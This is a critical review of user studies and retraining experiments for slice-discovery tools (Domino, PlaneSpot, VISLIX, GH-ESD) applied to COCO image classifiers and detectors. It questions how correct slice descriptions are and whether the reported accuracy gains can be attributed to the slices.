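The researchers trained a network on COCO photographs and ran two clustering methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for five classes: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. PlaneSpot groups images by the tested network's features and confidence. For comparison, the researchers also made groups of randomly chosen errors. The network only predicts which classes are present in an image and draws no boxes, although the researchers call it an object detection model. The study therefore provides little evidence about tools that analyse single objects.

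Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 images, with the errors marked, and didn't know which method had produced each group. For each one, the participant described where the network does badly and selected the images that fitted the description. Three people described each of the 60 groups, which gave 180 descriptions.

The researchers then checked the descriptions on other images. For "people feeding a giraffe", they used CLIP to rank the giraffe photographs by similarity to the phrase, looked through the 80 closest and kept up to 40 that fitted it. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical giraffe photographs. They found at least 15 fitting images for 136 of the descriptions and left out the other 44, which probably excluded many of the rarest groups.

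By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The tests treat the descriptions as independent, but each participant wrote 12 and three people described the same group, so the true uncertainty is larger than published.

Domino's result is encouraging, but more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. People who looked at 20 random errors, which requires no special software, were right about a third of the time.

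The percentages depend heavily on how one checks the descriptions. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical photographs. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. If it recognised 60% of broccoli on pizza, "broccoli on pizza" would count as a correct description because 60% is 28 points below the result for typical photographs, even though it is slightly above the 58% for all broccoli photographs.

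The researchers therefore repeated the check in two other ways. The first compares each group with the entire class. The second makes the same comparison but retrieves images that fit the description better than they fit the class name alone.

| Images shown | Compared with typical images | Compared with the whole class | Whole class, other retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
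| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The order is the same every time, so the conclusion that Domino helps is fairly safe. The share of correct descriptions is less certain, since it ranges from about half to almost nine tenths for Domino. The comparison with the whole class is closest to the usual definition of a failure slice, but it may be too strict because the images retrieved for each description are still easier than average.

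### Why a convincing slice can mislead

Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions of these groups also fitted more of the images, about 13 out of 20 compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct (a correlation of 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods.

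The likely reason is that these methods pick out errors and leave out similar images that the network got right. If a network misses 20% of all giraffes, including 20 of the 100 that stand next to zebras, those 20 misses form a coherent group even though the zebras don't affect the network's accuracy.

People also disagreed about what they saw. For 30% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three participants gave different descriptions, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25%. For one group, all three wrote some version of "broccoli on pizza". If a team relies on one engineer's reading of each slice, its list of weaknesses will depend considerably on who that engineer is. Several participants asked to see more images, which would have let them test their ideas before settling on one.

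### Experts using VISLIX

VISLIX offers some of what those participants asked for, since users can type a description and get matching detections. Yan and colleagues tested it with six practitioners who develop driver assistance and self-driving systems and average almost seven years of experience. After a ten-minute tutorial, each practitioner spent 30 minutes examining detectors for two of four classes: cars, people, dogs and chairs.

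The experts liked the tool, and several used it to find plausible weaknesses in the model, such as with chairs that people are sitting on. One expert noticed a dense cluster of errors involving people and horses on the map of errors, which the automatic clustering hadn't reported as a slice. He saved it as a new slice, which had a precision of only 0.32.

Two experts found the explanations superficial, and two raised problems with the dataset, including inconsistent labels. Yan and colleagues found that the software handles very small boxes poorly. It explained one slice from the chair detector as confusion with fabric, spheres and wigs, but the detections' small size was probably a large part of the problem. Telling the language model how much of the image each box covered didn't help. This weakness is serious because size strongly affects detection.

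This study can't show whether VISLIX leads people to correct conclusions. It had no comparison group working with random errors, and nobody checked the experts' conclusions against new images, as was done in the study with students. Experts may well interpret slices better than students do, but that is a guess.

### Repairing the model

If a slice describes a real weakness, training on more examples of it should help. Yan and colleagues tested this on the person detector, using eight slices the experts had saved. They picked training images that resembled the slices, either by comparing image embeddings or by matching CLIP scores to the slice descriptions. They then trained the detector for one more pass through the data.

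| Training | mAP |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 75.4 |
| Extra training on the original images | 72.7 |
| Extra training on images chosen by embedding | 78.8 |
| Extra training on images chosen by description | 78.5 |

Training on the chosen images raised the detector's score by about 3 points. But extra training on the original images lowered it by almost as much, so scores seem to move by a few points for reasons unrelated to the slices. The slices and the scores also appear to come from the same validation images. If so, the team chose training images to resemble its test images, and the gain on new photographs could be smaller.

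Results from classification suggest that better slice discovery doesn't necessarily make retraining more effective. Zhang and colleagues retrained classifiers using slices from four methods and measured accuracy on the group where each classifier did worst. On Waterbirds, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 90.4%, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.8 points between runs. On CelebA, GH-ESD reached 88.2%, LADDER 87.8%, Domino 82.7%, and FACTS only 60%. LADDER used its own retraining procedure, so its results don't isolate the quality of its slices.

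### The bicycle experiment

The only experiment that uses GH-ESD to repair a detector concerns bicycles partly hidden by a person. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained Faster R-CNN on 3,252 COCO images that contain bicycles. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version that gave extra weight to groups on which the detector was doing badly. All results are for the bicycle class.

| Training | mAP | Average recall |
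|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.20 | 39.33 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.58 | 41.14 |
| Fine-tuning with slice weighting | 33.59 | 47.09 |

Slice weighting works as follows. GH-ESD scores every bicycle for how well it fits "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and the software flags an image if any bicycle in it scores at least 0.9. Each class then forms two groups, one for flagged images and one for the rest, so there is a group for bicycles in flagged images and another for people in flagged images. All groups start with equal weight. After each training step, the software updates the weight q of every group u according to its loss L:

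q_u ← q_u × e^(ηL_u)

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Groups with high losses should gradually gain influence.

With the published settings, the group weights stay almost equal throughout training. The constant η is 0.00001, and ten passes through 3,252 images at 16 images per step take about 2,030 steps. Even if one group's loss were higher than another's by 1 at every step, its relative weight would grow only by a factor of e^0.0203, or about 2%. The gain of 5 points over ordinary fine-tuning must therefore come mostly from something other than the reweighting.

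One possible explanation is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network. It was five times as high with slice weighting as in ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the detector by only 1.4 points, and it might have improved it more with a higher learning rate.

Another possible reason for the improvement is that the groups are weighted equally. Suppose a set of images contains 90 people and 10 bicycles. If every object counts equally, bicycles have 10% of the influence on training. If each class counts equally, they have half. This alone could make the detector better at finding bicycles, even if the software had flagged images at random. The flags may still have helped, because they give bicycles in flagged images as much total weight as all other bicycles, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the flags from that of the other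 changes.

The results also cover all bicycles together. If the slice was the problem, most of the improvement should be among bicycles behind people, but the published scores don't include the separate miss rate needed to check this. They also don't include results for other classes, which might have got worse.

The team repeated each kind of fine-tuning three times, and mAP varied by less than 0.03 points. That variation reflects only the randomness of training on the same images from the same starting point, not how much the gain would vary between closed umbrellas, open suitcases and bicycles. Results from one class can show that a detector improved under this procedure, but not that knowing the slice caused the improvement or that the procedure would work for other slices.

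A more convincing experiment would use several classes and the same learning rate for every version. One version would use GH-ESD's flags, and another would flag the same number of images at random. If the first version reduced misses among bicycles behind people more than the second, and did the same for most other slices, the improvement would be due to the slices.
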